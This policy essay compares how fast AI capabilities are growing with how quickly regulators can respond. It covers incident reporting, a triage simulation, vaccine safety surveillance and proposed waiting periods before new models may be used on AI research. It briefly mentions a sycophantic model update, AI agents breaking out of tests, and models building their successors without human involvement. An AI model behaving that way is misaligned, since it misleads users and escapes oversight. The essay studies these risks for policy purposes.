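*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November paper for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a time horizon of $H_0$ today becomes $H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/3.6}$ after $t$ months.

| Interval | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's deadline for incident reports | 1.1-fold |
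| 90 days | California's usual gap between summaries of internal use | 1.8-fold |
| Six months | Updates to a Model Report in the EU | 3.2-fold |
| One year | California's public summary of incidents | 10-fold |
| Two years | A law that passes fairly quickly | 100-fold |

As time horizons double faster, regulators get proportionally less warning. According to METR (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a signal that came two doublings before a danger would have given about 13 months' warning, but it would give only about seven months now.

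These figures depend on how accurately METR has estimated the time people take to do its tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size equals more than four months of progress, so a rule that takes effect at a particular time horizon could start four months early or late.

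### Why risk need not grow as fast as the time horizon

METR's best result for a public model in November was 27 hours. If the trend continues, the best result a year later will be about 270 hours, but the models will not necessarily be ten times as dangerous.

Dangerous tasks mostly have some fixed length, and a longer time horizon makes less difference once models can usually complete them. For a task that takes a skilled person five hours, METR's S-shaped curve with the same steepness as before ($\beta = 0.6$) gives a success rate of 28% for a model with a one-hour time horizon, 60% with a ten-hour horizon, and 86% with a 100-hour horizon. The first tenfold increase in the horizon roughly doubles the success rate, and the second raises it by less than half.

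METR's tasks also differ from most harmful ones. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalise mistakes. An attacker may face an alert security team and get only one chance. METR's November update included some work that needs more judgement, and the results were less impressive. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

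Internal company data show a large gap between how models perform on benchmarks and on ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled people, while an expert in the exact field may be up to ten times as fast.

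AI agents are quickly getting better at real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

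Risk could also grow faster than the time horizon, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and more attackers can afford a cheap model. The doubling time is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it gives a regulator a rough idea of how quickly its test results go out of date.

### What each speed of response can still catch

**Within hours**, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can block an account, disconnect a test or restore an earlier version. OpenAI says it took about a day to withdraw the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. These steps work for behaviour that appears in use and causes harm gradually. They can also cut short an attack if someone knows whose model is responsible, which Hugging Face did not know until 11 days after the attack on it began.

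A regulator would have to respond to an incident report **within days**. The report comes too late to help the first victim, but it can prevent further harm if other developers have the same fault. Anthropic searched its own records and published three similar cases within nine days of OpenAI's announcement.

An outside evaluation that takes weeks, such as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, can find a trend that builds over several models. But it would have been too slow for a decision on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced after six weeks of internal use.

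**Within months,** a regulator can issue guidance to help hospitals or banks prepare for an ability that the leading models already have and cheaper ones will soon gain. Guidance about the ability would last longer than guidance about a single model, which could be out of date before an agency finishes consulting on it. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's first simulated network about a month after Mythos Preview was announced.

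Legislation takes years. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. That is too slow to respond to a particular emergent risk, but a law can give officials powers to use when one appears. About three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first requests for information.

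After some actions, it is too late for any of these responses. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away, and a legal order to recall the model can't retrieve the copies. It is also too late once a thief distributes stolen parameters or a model reveals how to make a weapon. For these risks, the four delays have to fit between the warning signal and the publication, theft or answer, even if the harm comes much later. Postponing publication for a month is reversible, because the developer can still publish afterwards.

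### When reports arrive faster than staff can read them

How long a regulator takes to decide also depends on how many other reports are waiting. An OECD monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) cites these figures and simulates a supervisor with the resources to handle only half of the incoming work.

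Each month the simulated supervisor receives an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Every report has a cost, which represents the staff time and other resources needed to deal with it. It also has an accessibility $a$ between 0 and 1, meaning how easily someone could run into or exploit the problem, and a potential damage $d$. Users mostly report common, mild problems that are cheap to check, while experts report rarer and worse ones that cost about five times as much. The supervisor combines the two measures into a priority score:

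$$p = \log(1 + a \cdot d)$$

Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months. They used the first three months only to set the supervisor's capacity. The last column below shows the average damage divided by the average cost.

| Policy | Average cost per report handled | Average potential damage per report handled | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
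|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 8.60 | 181 | 21 |
| Random order | 8.17 | 205 | 25 |
| Priority score | 11.18 | 559 | 50 |
| Priority score and variety of risks | 9.67 | 458 | 47 |

With the same resources, ranking reports by priority addressed about 2.4 times as much potential damage as taking them in order. Making room for different types of risk reduced that amount by only about 5%.

Handling reports in the order they arrive also creates a growing queue. The supervisor would handle about 21 of the 42 reports that arrive each month, so about 250 would be waiting after a year. A new report would then wait about a year, during which time horizons would grow tenfold.

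A regulator that copied the scoring method would need to be careful with the logarithm. It doesn't change how individual reports rank, but under the paper's formula the supervisor chooses the set of reports with the highest *total* score. Suppose one report describes a rare catastrophe, with $a = 0.3$ and $d = 100{,}000$, and two others describe a common nuisance, with $a = 0.7$ and $d = 300$. The catastrophe report scores 10.3 and the two nuisance reports score 10.7 together, even though $a \cdot d$ is 143 times as large for the catastrophe as for either nuisance. A supervisor who had time for either the catastrophe report or the two nuisance reports, but not all three, would therefore read the nuisance reports. Reading the highest-scoring report first avoids this.

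Ranking also does better in the simulation partly because the supervisor knows each report's potential damage exactly. A real official would have to guess it from a few paragraphs. Simulated users never report security or alignment problems, so the simulation can't show what happens when a user's complaint is the first sign of one. Cebrian and colleagues also applied their method to about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic, and again found that ranking dealt with the worst cases sooner. But they used an automatic toxicity rating in place of damage, and a polite request for help with a pathogen would probably get a low rating.

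In an extension of the model, people lose their incentive to send reports when the supervisor ignores them, and neglected problems return. Under ranking, experts gained more reason to report, while users and public testers lost theirs. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back. Users are often well placed to notice behaviour that no expert has thought to test for, so a regulator could lose one of its better sources on emergent risk. The regulator could reserve some staff time for a random sample of low-ranked reports, which would also show how often the ranking is wrong.

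### What older warning systems achieve

Privacy regulators in the EU have had this problem for years. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious enough breach of personal data, but Cebrian and colleagues cite the regulators who enforce it as their example of agencies with too few resources and a growing backlog. A strict deadline for companies achieves little if regulators then take months to review the report.

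The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity splits incident reporting into stages. An organisation that provides an essential service must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning can be short and uncertain, so a company doesn't need to understand an attack before reporting it. An AI developer could report a near miss in the same stages.

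Drug regulators have more experience with rare harms that trials are too small to reveal. In the United States, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and vaccines have a similar national reporting system. In August 1998 the government licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By the following July, after about 1.5 million doses, the system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the risk at around one in 10,000.

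The system worked, but it took more than ten months from licence to suspension. At the current pace, an AI time horizon would grow more than sevenfold in that time. A vaccine stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, so reports from the first month still count in the tenth. A chatbot's developer may have replaced the model by then, and a regulator would have to work out which of the old reports still apply. This would be easier if every report named the exact model version.

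### Buying time with a waiting period

A regulator that can't shorten its delays further could try to lengthen the lead time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

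His November essay proposes a legal rule that would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The rule is meant to prevent a loop in which each model builds the next without human involvement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each turn of such a loop leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, so there may still be time to introduce a rule.

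A study like METR's takes 77 days, so a 60-day wait would end before the results arrived, and a 90-day wait would leave 13 days for a decision. Either wait would cover only research on capabilities, so it would not address other dangers. A developer could still sell the model on the first day, and its agents could still break out of a test.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports how much delay the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts.

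| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

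Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but the same forecasting model predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The delay is small mainly because the postponement happens once and the company's other research continues, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor while a regulator gains less than a week.

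In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a runaway loop would need six more generations, so the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

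Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, whose own motives nobody checks, and that the leading companies would end up writing rules to keep others out. His objection is stronger against the power to extend the wait than against the wait itself, because a fixed period would start and end automatically. Legislators could limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting a court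 review each extension.

### When to act on an alarm that may be false

Responding faster usually means responding to weaker evidence, and so to more false alarms. Suppose that an alarm is correct with probability $q$, that acting on a correct alarm prevents harm worth $H$, and that acting on a false one costs $C$. Acting is worthwhile on average if

$$qH > (1-q)C$$

In the earlier example of an agency that screens 200 models, 10 of its 29 alarms were correct. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the action prevents more than 1.9 times as much harm when an alarm is correct as it causes when an alarm is false. Extra monitoring would easily meet that threshold. A three-month ban might not, since banning all 29 models would keep the 19 harmless ones off the market for a total of almost five years. People would go without any help those models could have given them, such as in diagnosing an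 illness or fixing a security flaw.

False alarms also use up staff time. If the agency followed every alarm with a study as large as METR's, which took about 27 person-weeks, the 19 false ones would take roughly ten years of one person's work. Developers might run fewer tests if every odd result could lead to a ban. A regulator with a record of false alarms would also find it harder to persuade anyone when a real danger appeared.

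Even a correct alarm can lead to a harmful response. RotaShield's manufacturer withdrew it because of the risk to American infants, few of whom died of rotavirus. In poorer countries the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine would probably have saved many more of them than it harmed. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the American market until 2006.

AI companies have already responded to uncertain evidence with a less disruptive measure. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models in 2025 that might have helped someone make a biological or other weapon. None of the companies could confirm the danger or rule it out, so they released the models with stronger safeguards. If the models were not dangerous, the safeguards blocked a few legitimate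 answers for some users, and the companies could relax them later. They would not have had that option if they had published the models' parameters.
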